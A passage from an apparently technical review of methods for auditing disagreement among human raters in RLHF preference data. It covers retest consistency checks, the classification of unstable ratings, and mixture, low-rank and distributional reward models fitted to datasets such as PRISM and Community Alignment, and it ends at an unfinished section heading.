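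Stating the audience in the prompt is usually a better way than stating the length to test whether raters disagree because the prompt is ambiguous or because their tastes differ. A rater who dislikes long answers will still choose one if the user asks for 500 words, so stating the length will shrink the disagreement in both cases. But if the prompt says that the reader is a beginner, raters who had imagined different readers should converge, while those with different tastes in length can still disagree. A stated length is useful for checking attention. If the prompt asks for one sentence and only one answer complies, raters who split evenly are probably not reading carefully.

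### Cycles in majority preferences

Some tests look for division in the majority's choices instead of tracking individual raters. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, gives the example of three equal-sized groups who rank three options as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, respectively. Two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The majority's preferences form a cycle even though each person's are consistent.

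In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) counted such cycles to find out whether graphic designers fall into factions. Panels of five designers compared four AI-generated images for each of 80 prompts on each of nine criteria. Random rankings would produce a cycle on 21% of prompts. The observed rates for the nine criteria ranged from 6% to 15%, and four were significantly below 21%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the designers share a weak preference and do not fall into factions.

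A high cycle rate is evidence of certain kinds of division, but a low one doesn't show that raters agree. Suppose designers belong to two camps with exactly opposite rankings. Any panel of five has a majority from one camp, which wins every vote, so there are no cycles. A population split between people who want long answers and people who want short ones would therefore look united on this test.

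Even without a cycle, pooled choices can be inconsistent with a single set of scores. In an experiment Si describes, people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks 61% of the time. If everyone had the same scores, KitKat should beat fruit snacks by more than it beats M&M's. The figures would make sense if 58% of people rank the snacks KitKat, M&M's, fruit, and most of the rest put fruit first, or if people find chocolate and fruit hard to compare. Si's test checks whether a mixture of people with different but consistent preferences could produce the observed choices, allowing for sampling error. In both experiments Si analysed, differences between people were enough to explain the choices. Because the test doesn't show that this explanation is the right one, an auditor who knows which rater made each choice should use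 that information.

### Testing for a common taste or a difference between groups

If the auditor knows which rater gave each label, a likelihood-ratio test can check whether raters share a preference. The auditor fits one model in which all raters share a coefficient and another in which each has their own, then compares their fit. For example, if one rater chose the longer answer in 70 of 100 pairs and another in 50 of 100, giving them separate rates instead of a shared 60% raises the log-likelihood by 4.2. The test statistic is twice that, or 8.4. If the raters did share a rate, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about one time in 20. The usual cutoffs become unreliable when there are many raters with few labels each, but the auditor can instead compare the statistic with its values on shuffled data.

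An auditor can compare two known groups, such as experts and crowdworkers, with a two-sample test. Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020) developed one that makes almost no assumptions about how people choose. It requires more than one vote per pair from each group, because with a single vote, two groups choosing at random would disagree on half the pairs, and so would two groups with firm but unrelated preferences. In a separate test on rankings of sushi, Rastogi and colleagues found differences by age, gender and region. The sushi rankings that Zhu and colleagues used for comparison had a cycle rate of only 11%, which is another reason not to treat a low rate as proof of a shared taste.

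A difference between two groups of raters suggests different preferences only if it is larger than the difference between random groups of the same people. Jha found that when both experts in MultiPref agreed and both crowdworkers agreed, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. But if all four raters shared the same preference and each erred 18% of the time, the unanimous pairs would still contradict each other about 9% of the time. Switching from experts to crowdworkers also changed each language model's overall win rate by only about two percentage points. So the 9.2% is weak evidence that experts and crowdworkers want different things.

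To check whether a difference between groups could be due to chance, an auditor can reassign raters to groups at random and repeat the comparison. *GRASP* (2023) does this with raters' demographic profiles, and *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) compares the polarisation between groups with that between random divisions of the raters. The auditor should keep all of a rater's labels together. Shuffling individual labels would spread each rater's habits across the groups, and then a real group that happened to include two people with strong tastes could look distinctive. Finding no difference between groups doesn't rule out disagreement, because every group could contain raters on both sides.

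### Disagreement created by presentation order

Randomising the order of answers keeps a habit of picking one side from biasing the average, but it can make raters appear to disagree. For example, raters who always click the left-hand answer will split evenly between the two answers if half of them see each order.

Broukhim and colleagues showed raters answers one after the other, and the raters scored the second slightly higher. The researchers warn that balancing the order inflates disagreement between individuals. They suggest that this explains why one measure of agreement was near zero (0.03 for text), although agreement on the underlying scores was 0.23. Part of the cause may be that they recorded whether raters chose the first or second answer, so two people who preferred the same answer but saw it in different positions counted as disagreeing. An auditor should recode every choice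 as "longer" or "shorter" before calculating agreement.

Answer order probably has a small effect in typical preference data. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports a 5.1% difference in preference between the two positions. If order pushes all raters in the same direction, a gap of that size can lower between-rater agreement by at most 2.6 percentage points. Larger effects could still cancel out in the average if some raters habitually choose the first answer and others the second. The term a_j in the random-slope regression estimates these habits, if the auditor has recorded the order each rater saw.

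## Asking the same raters again to see whether their differences last

The comparisons between raters can show that one person chose long answers more often than another during a round of labelling, but not that either would choose the same way next month. A rater in a hurry that day may have picked short answers all session. The shuffling test would correctly find a consistent difference, even though it came from hurrying rather than from the rater's taste.

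The direct test is to show people the same pairs again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small retest. Participants compared two chatbot answers to questions from their own chat history, one of them written with access to stored facts about the participant. Three days later, ten participants repeated 75 of these comparisons without seeing their first choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time overall, 74% when they had first called it much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

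A repeat rate of 68% has more than one explanation. It could come from raters who pick their favoured answer 80% of the time on every pair (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68), or from raters who have a firm preference on 36% of pairs and choose at random between the two answers on the rest. The scale also included a tie, and a switch to "about the same" counted as a change.

In response, the researchers left the "slightly better" labels out of their reward model's data. With so few repeats, the 15-point gap between strong and weak preferences could be due to chance. Dropping weak preferences could also change the lean an auditor is trying to diagnose, since many people who prefer longer answers may prefer them only slightly.

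### Four consistency checks

Ghafouri and colleagues describe four checks. In each, raters are asked for the same judgement twice, with a change that shouldn't matter to someone with a settled preference.

| Check | What changes | What inconsistency suggests | A cheap way to run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over time | The date | The rater has no settled preference, or was careless | Repeat 5–8% of each rater's items, at least 20 items apart and ideally in another session |
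| Over wording | The phrasing, but not the meaning | The rater reacts to surface details | Write two versions of 10–15% of items and give them to different raters |
| Over order | Which answer comes first | The rater isn't weighing both answers | Redraw the order for each repeat, then compare repeats with the same order and the reverse order |
| Across related items | The topic, but not the feature | The rater has no general position on the feature | Compare each rater's rate of choosing long answers in two halves of the existing labels |

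The first check is inexpensive. In Ghafouri and colleagues' example, five raters each judge 2,000 items at 50 cents per judgement, for a total of $5,000. Repeating 5% of the items adds $250.

The recommended 15 to 20 repeats per rater are too few to judge individuals on two-way choices. If the auditor keeps only raters who match their first choice on at least 14 of 20 repeats, about 6% of those who choose at random will be kept, and about half of those who pick their favoured answer 80% of the time will be dropped. Pooled over 100 raters, the same repeats give a precise estimate of consistency across the dataset, so they are better used for that than for dismissing people.

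The two versions in the wording check must ask for the same thing. "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" meet that requirement, but "Is this response accurate and complete?" asks for more than "Is this response accurate?" Giving the versions to different raters shows whether wording changes the average rating. To show whether wording changes a particular person's rating, the check has to have that person judge the response under both versions, preferably days apart.

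Another check across items looks for cycles in one person's choices rather than the majority's. Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, proposes this check because it needs no second session, but it doesn't suit most preference data. When raters must choose a winner, random choices avoid a cycle 75% of the time, so the absence of a cycle is weak evidence that a rater is consistent. A cycle may also be reasonable if the criterion is as broad as "overall quality", since a rater could compare one pair on accuracy and another on tone.

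### Raters who remember their first choice

Raters who remember and repeat their first choice make disagreement look more stable than it is. A second session can also make preferences look less stable than they are if raters are tired. Amidei cites the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff's warning that tired raters get distracted and relax their standards.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment which suggests that people remember their choices poorly, or at least seldom act on what they remember. Fifty people chose between pairs of AI answers and then explained their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page secretly showed the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants did not notice or object to 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer shown in its place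 as "specific and accurate".

Participants had already made their choices before each swap, so the 91% is not an error rate for labels. Wu did not show them the original pair again, so we can't tell from the experiment how many would have chosen differently. Some participants gave reasons that fitted their original choice but did not report a swap, so asking raters whether they remember a pair will probably miss some of the influence of memory.

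A better approach is for the auditor to assign each repeat at random to either later in the same session or two weeks later. If agreement is 80% in the same session and 68% after two weeks, either the raters' memories faded or their preferences changed. In both cases, 68% is the safer figure for a claim about lasting preferences.

Equivalent pairs reduce the effect of memory further. An auditor might follow the question about gold and silver necklaces with one about leather and metal watch straps, again with one long answer and one short one. Suppose the same rater makes matching choices on the two questions 62% of the time, while two different raters, each judging one of the questions, match 56% of the time. Memory of a particular answer is unlikely to explain the 6-point difference. This method misses preferences that apply only to necklaces, so it may underestimate stable differences,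 whereas exact repeats overestimate them.

### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

Survey researchers have studied unstable answers for decades. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. They seemed to have had no opinion and to have answered anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the same thing happens in RLHF, particularly when raters judge values or unfamiliar subjects. They sort responses into four types:

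- A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone with no preference. They recommend excluding it or giving it less weight.
- A *constructed preference* is one the rater forms on the spot from whatever stands out. It contains some information about what the rater values, but a different wording could produce a different answer. The remedy is to ask the question better.
- A *measurement artifact* comes from a failure of the task, such as a misunderstood scale or an answer the rater didn't read. The remedy is to fix the task or screen raters.
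- A *genuine preference* reflects the rater's values or tastes, even if these aren't fully settled. It is suitable for training, including training that represents several points of view.

To see how these types appear in real data, they took 44 cases from PRISM in which one person had scored the same answer to the same prompt differently. The scores differed by 15 to 90 points on a 100-point scale, and by 35 on average.

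| Type | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | An accurate answer about whether one can bury a geocache | 89, 15 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | An answer that merely repeated the prompt | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 (2%) | Agreement that someone who leads an insurrection can't be a good person | 63, 85 |

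Under this scheme, one rater's scores of 10, 50 and 100 for the "Hello" exchange were also a non-attitude. A rater could find the neutral answer about Kanye West balanced one day and evasive another.

The percentages describe only the 44 inconsistent cases, which the researchers selected for having scores at least 15 points apart, so they don't mean that 57% of all PRISM labels are non-attitudes. The researchers also assigned the categories by interpreting the content, since nobody asked the raters what they were thinking. All 18 generic exchanges, such as greetings, were classified as non-attitudes, but this is weak evidence that the categories are right because the researchers had used the type of content to help assign them.

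A rater's scores can also change while their preference stays the same. If a rater gave the neutral answer 87 and then 54, but would have given the competing answer 40 both times, they would have chosen the neutral answer in both sessions. The three-day retest of pairwise choices is therefore more relevant to preference labels, although it had only ten participants.

Random labels can still affect a reward model. Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF after swapping the chosen and rejected answers in some pairs. Swapping 10% lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, so an accuracy test would probably not reveal the damage. When Wu swapped half the labels at random, which left no information about preference, the correlation between answer length and score rose from 0.16 to 0.39. The gaps between scores shrank, but best-of-N selection with this reward model could still favour long answers,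 even though the labels did not.

### How common is inconsistency?

Ghafouri and colleagues also searched two datasets for similar prompts scored by the same person. They counted two scores as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 near-duplicate pairs were inconsistent (19.9%), and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 similar pairs were inconsistent (35.7%).

In all but one of PRISM's 136 inconsistent cases the prompts were identical, but the answers were identical in only 65. Requiring the same language model as well left the 44 cases above. In the 71 cases where the answers differed, the rater may have liked one answer more than the other. The PRISM figure is therefore not a retest rate. Calculating the share of exact repeats that were inconsistent would also require the number of consistent ones, which the paper doesn't give.

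The paper also reports that the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs, which is harder to reconcile with the 19.9%. The higher figure fits a much larger set in the paper's appendix, which has 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold and an overall inconsistency rate of 54.9%. If most of these pairs compare different answers to one prompt, a gap of 15 points is an ordinary preference.

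*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts. The 673 comparisons involve only seven pairs of prompts. Four of the pairs differ in ways that should affect the score, such as how graphic a story about animal cruelty would be. The other three ask for the same thing in different words. On these, raters' two scores differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time and by more than 30 points 17% of the time. Large differences occurred 5% of the time for harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives and 24% of the time for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, which one rater scored 100 and 0.

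Even these three pairs, which a single researcher judged to be equivalent, may not be perfectly so. On average, raters scored one reactor prompt 15 points higher than the other, so many may have thought the same difference in wording mattered.

Some disagreement does last. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) reports a case study in which stable tendencies of individual annotators, and lasting agreement or disagreement between particular annotators, explained more than the ambiguity of the items did. How much disagreement lasts evidently depends on the task, so an auditor can't rely on a rate from another dataset.

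### Removing inconsistent raters

Filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 17 of the 150 PluriHarms prompts, or about 11%, though Ghafouri and colleagues report 18.6%. They repeatedly drew five raters and called a prompt harmful if most of the five scored it above the midpoint. The 17 flips came from drawing from the more consistent half of raters instead of from everyone. Drawing from the less consistent half flipped 11 verdicts, and the 18.6% figure appears to add the two counts together.

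"Inconsistent" also has a different meaning here. The researchers measured how much each person's scores varied among prompts on one theme, compared with random sets of that person's scores. Someone who scores every prompt about child safety near 90 counts as consistent, while someone who separates mild prompts from serious ones may not. This could help explain why the more consistent half gave higher harm scores. Li and colleagues had also chosen many borderline prompts, whose verdicts flip easily. Removing random halves of the raters would show how many verdicts to expect to flip regardless of the raters' consistency.

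Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces a better reward model. They also found that age, education, politics and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so an auditor can't replace retesting with screening raters on these traits.

One objection they answer is that a richer statistical model could treat the inconsistency as noise, for example by estimating each rater's reliability. They reply that the four types need different treatments, and that the errors push harm scores in one direction. The first reply is stronger, because a model can adjust for a rater who always scores low, but if each person judges each item only once, it can't distinguish someone with no view from someone whose view depends on the wording.

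The other objection is that raters were inattentive. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and judge clear cases consistently, and that it varies with wording and content. This makes it unlikely that raters ignored the material completely, but they may have skimmed it. A person who skims can pass an attention check and still miss the details that decide a difficult case. Recording reading time on the repeated pairs would help show whether this happened, as would paying some raters to take longer.

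### Consistent answers to different questions

If one rater takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another takes it to mean "emotionally supportive", each will repeat their own answer each time. As with the PostgreSQL prompt, retesting them won't reveal that they interpret the word differently.

Instructions are often vague enough that one rater may choose the answer they like while another chooses the one they think the company wants. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) deliberately gave its 1,500 participants no guidelines on what makes a good answer. Other projects don't ask for the rater's own preference. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points to OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose developers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers.

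Psychologists look for such problems with *differential item functioning* analysis, which checks whether people with the same overall level of a trait answer a question differently depending on their group. To apply this to length, an auditor could match nurses and engineers who choose the longer answer equally often across 40 pairs, then compare the two groups' choices on each pair. If 80% of the matched engineers but 40% of the matched nurses choose the longer answer to a message about grief, that pair may mean something different to the two groups.

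Researchers must choose the groups before the analysis, which can miss a difference that affects every pair. If all the engineers read "helpful" as "informative" on every pair, they will choose longer answers overall, and matching will hide the reason. Differential functioning can also reflect a real difference in taste about one kind of prompt, so someone still has to investigate the flagged pairs.

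*Rating the Raters* (2026) describes a stricter approach, Rasch measurement, which requires a set of questions to work the same way for all raters. Researchers keep the measurement model fixed even if the responses don't fit it. The paper's example is a hate speech dataset in which raters answer ten questions about each comment instead of giving one overall verdict. An auditor could similarly replace "Which answer is better?" with separate questions about accuracy, detail and tone.

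Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they interpret the criteria, which can reveal interpretations that nobody anticipated. Relying on people's explanations of past choices is risky, because Wu's participants readily justified choices they hadn't made. The interviewer can instead ask a rater what "helpful" means, use the answer to predict the rater's choices on new pairs, and check the predictions.

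As a final step, the auditor checks whether raters disagree about what "helpful" means or about which answer they want. The auditor asks everyone which answer is more informative, which is more supportive, and which they would rather receive. If raters agree on the first two questions but split on the third, they want different things. If they agree on all three and split only over which answer is more "helpful", they interpret the word differently.

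### When working conditions shift everyone's choices

A preference can also be consistent because the conditions that produced it haven't changed. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stressful or distressing work may lead raters to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. This is a hypothesis, since most of the evidence of strain comes from content moderation and there is little direct evidence about people who compare chatbot answers.

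If strain makes raters favor validating answers, ordinary agreement checks would miss it. Suppose rested raters choose the validating answer 60% of the time and strained raters choose it 75% of the time. If all the raters were strained, repeat agreement and between-rater agreement would both rise from 0.52 to 0.63. The data would look more reliable, and the difference between the two measures, which reflects stable disagreement, would stay at zero. The auditor would report a shared rater bias without learning that it depends on working conditions.

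More labels wouldn't remove the shift either. In an illustration by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, strain affects 20% of labels and raises the chance of choosing a certain kind of answer by 15 percentage points. The average then moves by 3 points, however many labels the developer collects. Testing the reward model on new labels from the same workforce wouldn't reveal the shift, because those labels would contain it too.

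Retesting can expose this drift if conditions change between sessions and the auditor compares averages as well as individual choices. In the example above, the validating answer's share would fall from 75% to 60% once the raters had rested. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk recommend looking for drift during sessions, after runs of distressing prompts, and across many raters at once. Drift that remains after controlling for topic, model version and changes to the instructions would support the hypothesis, and stable choices would weaken it.

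They also propose an audit of trained models, using 200 prompts split equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral requests and ambiguous safety cases. The audit would measure how quickly and strongly each model validates the user, and whether it does so mainly when the user is distressed. Their planned pilot uses three training stages of Tulu 3, an open language model, to check that these measures work. The pilot can't test the cause, because Tulu 3's preference training used ratings from GPT-4o and differences between the stages could come from many other parts of training.

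Evidence about the cause has to come from raters. An auditor can place the same controlled pairs at random points early and late in ordinary shifts, and record breaks and what each rater has just read. Random placement separates the effect of a long shift from differences between prompts, without exposing anyone to extra distressing material. But it tests only fatigue and other changes within a shift. Strain that builds up over months would affect the early pairs too, so detecting it would require following raters over time or comparing groups who work under different conditions.

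## Fitting models that allow several kinds of rater

Comparing raters can show that they differ, and retesting them can show that the differences last. A developer who wants to serve each group also needs to know how many kinds of rater there are, how common each kind is and what each prefers. Statistical models can estimate all three, but they often return several kinds of rater when the data contain only one, so an auditor has to check the results.

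### A mixture of Bradley–Terry models

A mixture model assumes that every rater belongs to one of a few hidden types, each with its own scores. With two types, where the first makes up a share s of raters,

P(a random rater prefers A to B) = s × P₁ + (1 − s) × P₂

Here P₁ and P₂ are the Bradley–Terry probabilities calculated from each type's scores. A rater's type stays the same across labels, so linking labels by rater gives far more information about the types than pooling them.

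The usual fitting method, expectation-maximisation, alternates between sorting the raters and estimating the scores:

1. Guess the share and the scores of each type.
2. For each rater, calculate how probable their labels would be under each type, and multiply by that type's share. Convert the results into the probability that the rater belongs to each type.
3. Refit each type's scores to everyone's labels, weighting each label by the probability that its rater belongs to that type. Set each type's share to the average of those probabilities.
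4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

Suppose two types are equally common, and the first picks the longer answer with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1. One rater picked the longer answer 4 times in 5. In step 2, the odds that this rater belongs to the first type are

(0.9⁴ × 0.1) / (0.1⁴ × 0.9) = 9³ = 729 to 1

If the types' probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 instead, the odds are only 1.5³, or 3.4 to 1, a 77% chance. Assigning each rater to the more likely type would misplace 32% of raters with five labels each, 15% with 25 and about 2% with 100. Expectation-maximisation works better because it counts an uncertain rater partly towards both types.

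Suppose half the raters picked the longer answer in 4 of 5 comparisons and the other half picked it in 1 of 5. The auditor starts by guessing that the first type of rater picks the longer answer at a rate of 0.6 and the second type at a rate of 0.4. Each rater in the first half then has a 77% chance of belonging to the first type, and each rater in the second half has a 23% chance. The refitted rate for the first type is (0.77 × 4 + 0.23 × 1) / 5 = 0.66. This rate rises to 0.73 and then 0.77 in the next two rounds and settles at 0.79, while the second type's rate settles at 0.21.

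The result depends on the starting guess. If the auditor had started both types at 0.5, every rater would have been equally likely to belong to either type, and the rates would have stayed at 0.5. Each round makes the observed labels at least as probable as before, but the process can stop at a solution that is better than those near it but not the best overall. The standard practice is to run the fit from many starting points and keep the solution that makes the labels most probable.

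### When labels can reveal the types

A model is identifiable if only one set of shares and scores could produce the observed choice probabilities. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, proved that a mixture of two Bradley–Terry types is identifiable from pooled choices among five or more items, except in special cases that random scores would almost never produce. The order of the two types is arbitrary, so swapping them doesn't count as a different solution.

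Counting unknowns and pairs shows why five items might be enough. Only differences between scores matter, so with four items, each of the two types has three free scores. Adding the share of raters who belong to the first type makes seven unknowns, but there are only six pairs to compare. Five items give nine unknowns and ten pairs. Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a single solution, and ruling out other solutions took algebraic geometry and a computer check.

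One exception is the population described earlier, split evenly between people who love length and people who hate it just as strongly. The types are also hard to detect when the two groups are nearly opposite and nearly equal in size, because every pair then splits close to 50–50 and sampling error can hide the small departures that would reveal them. The theorem assumes the probabilities are known exactly, so it doesn't give the number of labels an auditor would need. It also covers only two types. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, a review by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), calls such mixtures "notoriously difficult to analyze".

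Typical preference data do not meet the five-item condition, because each prompt has only two answers. An auditor could collect five answers to each prompt and have many people judge all ten pairs, but recording who gave each label is much cheaper.

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons*, use rater identities to group raters by type, then fit one Bradley–Terry model per group. Two raters of the same type may have no pair in common, because 100 items make 4,950 possible pairs and each rater judges only a few. The researchers therefore calculate each item's wins minus its losses for each rater, which gives 100 numbers per rater, and group raters whose numbers are similar. They prove that this recovers nearly every rater's item scores, even if a few raters end up in the wrong group. When there are about as many raters as items, the number of comparisons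 each rater must give grows with the square of the number of types, and only slowly with the number of items.

Raters of language models rarely judge the same answers, so an auditor would instead score each rater by how often they chose the longer answer minus how often they chose the shorter one, and do the same for flattery and hedging. Wu and colleagues also use one random part of the labels to group the raters and another to estimate the scores. This is worth copying because using the same labels for both would let chance patterns in the choices make the groups look more different than they are.

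### A weight vector for each rater

Real raters may not fall into distinct types. A low-rank model allows for this by giving everyone the same few basic scores and letting each rater weight them differently:

score for rater j = w₁ⱼ × (basic score 1) + w₂ⱼ × (basic score 2) + …

A low-rank model is similar to the random-slope regression in the section on comparing raters, but it learns its basic scores from the labels instead of using features the auditor chose in advance. A language model represents a prompt and answer as thousands of numbers, and the low-rank model finds a few combinations of these numbers that best explain how raters' choices vary.

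In LoRe, a low-rank method from 2025, each rater's weights on the basic scores can't be negative and must add up to one, so with a single basic score every rater ranks all answers identically. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) allows negative weights, so one person can reward what another penalises. On artificial raters with planted tastes, this method predicted 89% of choices with one basic score, compared with 51% for LoRe. It also splits each rater's weights into a part that all raters share and a personal deviation, to measure how much the deviations add.

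The basic scores have no fixed meaning when the weights are unrestricted, so labels such as "the length dimension" are unreliable. Suppose one fit uses "length" and "warmth" as its basic scores, and a rater who cares only about length has weights of 1 and 0. Another fit might use "length plus warmth" and "length minus warmth", give the same rater weights of ½ and ½, and make identical predictions. An auditor should therefore interpret each rater's complete score, not the individual basic scores.

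A third kind of model lets only the strength of preferences vary. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) trains language models directly on preference labels and treats the strength behind each label as a random draw from an estimated distribution. The method needs no rater identities. But strength is always positive, so the model can describe raters who care a little or a lot about length, but not raters who want opposite things. A wide estimated distribution on PRISM or Community Alignment would therefore not be evidence of two opposing groups of raters.

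### Predicting a spread of scores

Mixture models and low-rank models need several labels from each rater. A distributional reward model instead needs several labels on each pair. It predicts how widely opinions of an answer vary, but not which raters hold which opinion.

The reason for fitting these models is that ordinary reward models don't seem to detect when raters are divided. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 scores, merged across raters. Its scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner and 1.22 when they were divided. When raters strongly preferred opposite answers, the average gap was 1.34, or 85% of the gap when they agreed. It was 0.86 for pairs that most raters called a tie. On MultiPref, a language model acting as a judge named a winner about as often when raters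 were divided (73.8% of pairs) as when they agreed (73.1%).

Merged labels partly explain the problem, because a two-to-one vote and a unanimous one give the same winner. But the researchers found the same problem when they trained on every rater's label. Training this way made a Bradley–Terry model less decisive even on MultiPref pairs where raters agreed, with its average confidence falling from 79% to 67%. Some of the apparent decisiveness may also be error. These models matched raters' choices only about two-thirds of the time, and the researchers measured the size of the gap regardless of which answer it favoured, so mistaken scores also counted as decisive.

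Their alternative describes each answer's score by a mean and a variance. The difference between two scores then has a bell-shaped distribution, which they divide into regions. A difference within 0.5 of zero counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and one above 1.5 as a strong preference. Training adjusts the means and variances until the predicted share in each region matches the raters' labels.

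Suppose two answers have the same mean score. If the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.3, the model predicts that 90% of raters will call the pair a tie. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts 20% ties, with 23% of raters strongly preferring each answer. An ordinary reward model would score the answers equally in both cases, so it could not distinguish indifferent raters from divided ones.

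Zhang and colleagues use AUROC to measure how well a model detects divided pairs. AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen divided pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen undivided pair, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | AUROC, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
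| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Full distribution over scores 1 to 5 | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The best distributional model improves AUROC by about 0.16 on each dataset. On MultiPref, this is the mean-and-variance model, which loses no accuracy compared with Bradley–Terry. On HelpSteer2, it is the model that predicts the full distribution, which is about 2 points less accurate than Bradley–Terry. The mean-and-variance model keeps its accuracy there but improves AUROC by only about 0.09. Distributional models are therefore useful for choosing which pairs to send to more raters, but they still detect disagreement weakly. At an AUROC of 0.615, a model given one pair that raters disagree on and one that they agree on ranks the two the wrong way round nearly 40% of the time.

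A large predicted spread also doesn't show why raters disagree. Zhang and colleagues used the five-score model to rank the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark built from real user requests, and read the 50 ranked most divisive. In 21 of these, some answers complied and others refused, and in eight the prompt was underspecified. The training labels don't show whether a rater would make the same choice again, so inconsistent raters can widen the spread just as raters who disagree with each other do.

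### Conflicting evidence on Community Alignment

Two teams have fitted rater-specific weights to Community Alignment and reached different conclusions. The dataset is good for this because it has many comparisons from each rater. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), who built it, report in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* a median of 67 comparisons per rater, compared with 19 in PRISM.

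Eldagla and colleagues found no benefit from modelling raters' personal deviations. They fitted their low-rank model to 200 English-language raters with a median of 225 pairs each (one choice among several answers can supply more than one pair). The shared part of the model was about 3 percentage points more accurate on held-out choices than the reward model they started from. Adding the personal deviations lowered accuracy by 0.07 percentage points. On PRISM, too, a rater's own weights predicted their choices no better than another rater's weights did.

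The result was the same in several further tests. Removing the penalty that keeps personal deviations small made no difference, and neither did keeping only the 37 raters with at least 250 pairs. In another test, the shared part was fitted to 140 raters and personal weights were learned for 60 new ones. The personal weights lowered accuracy by 1.2 points with five pairs per new rater, and still didn't help with 50.

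Movva and colleagues found a small gain from letting the weight on one feature vary by rater. They first fitted a random-slope regression for each feature that their autoencoder had discovered. Raters differed most on whether an answer used paragraphs or lists. They disliked paragraphs on average, with a coefficient of −0.37, but the standard deviation across raters was 0.42, which implies that about 18% preferred them. No other feature had a standard deviation above 0.22. Giving each rater a personal weight on this feature alone raised AUC (the same ranking measure, applied to predicted choices) by up to 1.1% with 16 conversations per rater.

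| | Eldagla and colleagues | Movva and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What varies by rater | Weights on up to 20 learned basic scores | Weight on one feature, paragraphs or lists |
| Labels per rater | Median of 225 pairs, some held out | Up to 16 conversations for fitting |
| Information about each answer | Prompt and answer, as a reward model represents them | Answer only, as 32 features |
| Baseline | Shared part of the same model | Shared model fitted to less active raters |
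| Measure | Accuracy | AUC |
| Gain from rater weights | −0.07 points | Up to 1.1% |

The difference in measures probably doesn't explain the conflict. A 1.1% rise in AUC would correspond to somewhat less than one percentage point of accuracy, and the estimate from Eldagla and colleagues varied by only about 0.2 points between runs.

The number of weights is a better explanation. If raters differ noticeably on one feature and hardly at all on the others, estimating many weights per rater adds more noise than information. The penalty in Reward Basis Decomposition also applies equally to every direction, so it can't leave one preference free while holding the rest fixed. Movva and colleagues did this by using the measured spread between raters to set how far a personal weight could move. They consider Community Alignment too sparse to estimate many features at once, which is consistent with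 the other team's result.

Apparent differences between raters could also come from their prompts. Raters in Community Alignment write most of their own prompts, and the model Movva and colleagues use doesn't take them as input. Someone who mostly asks for help drafting letters will tend to choose prose, and someone who plans trips will tend to choose lists. A personal weight would improve predictions for both, even if they would make the same choice given the same request. Eldagla and colleagues represent the prompt and answer together, so their shared scores could already account for some of this effect.

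The gain from personal weights could also come from the choice of baseline. Movva and colleagues fitted the shared model to the less active half of the raters and tested personal weights on the more active half. If active raters as a group like lists more than the others do, each personal weight would correct for that group difference, and the gain would not be evidence that active raters differ from one another. To check, the researchers could give each active rater the weight of another active rater who writes similar prompts. If the gain disappears after this swap, it comes from personal taste.

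Community Alignment raters probably share most of the preferences that these models can detect, and they may differ modestly over formatting. Both results provide little evidence about length. Eldagla and colleagues report that the answer with more words won only 50.8% of 66,540 held-out pairs, and the dataset's creators had varied the answers by values, not by length.

### How a fit can mislead

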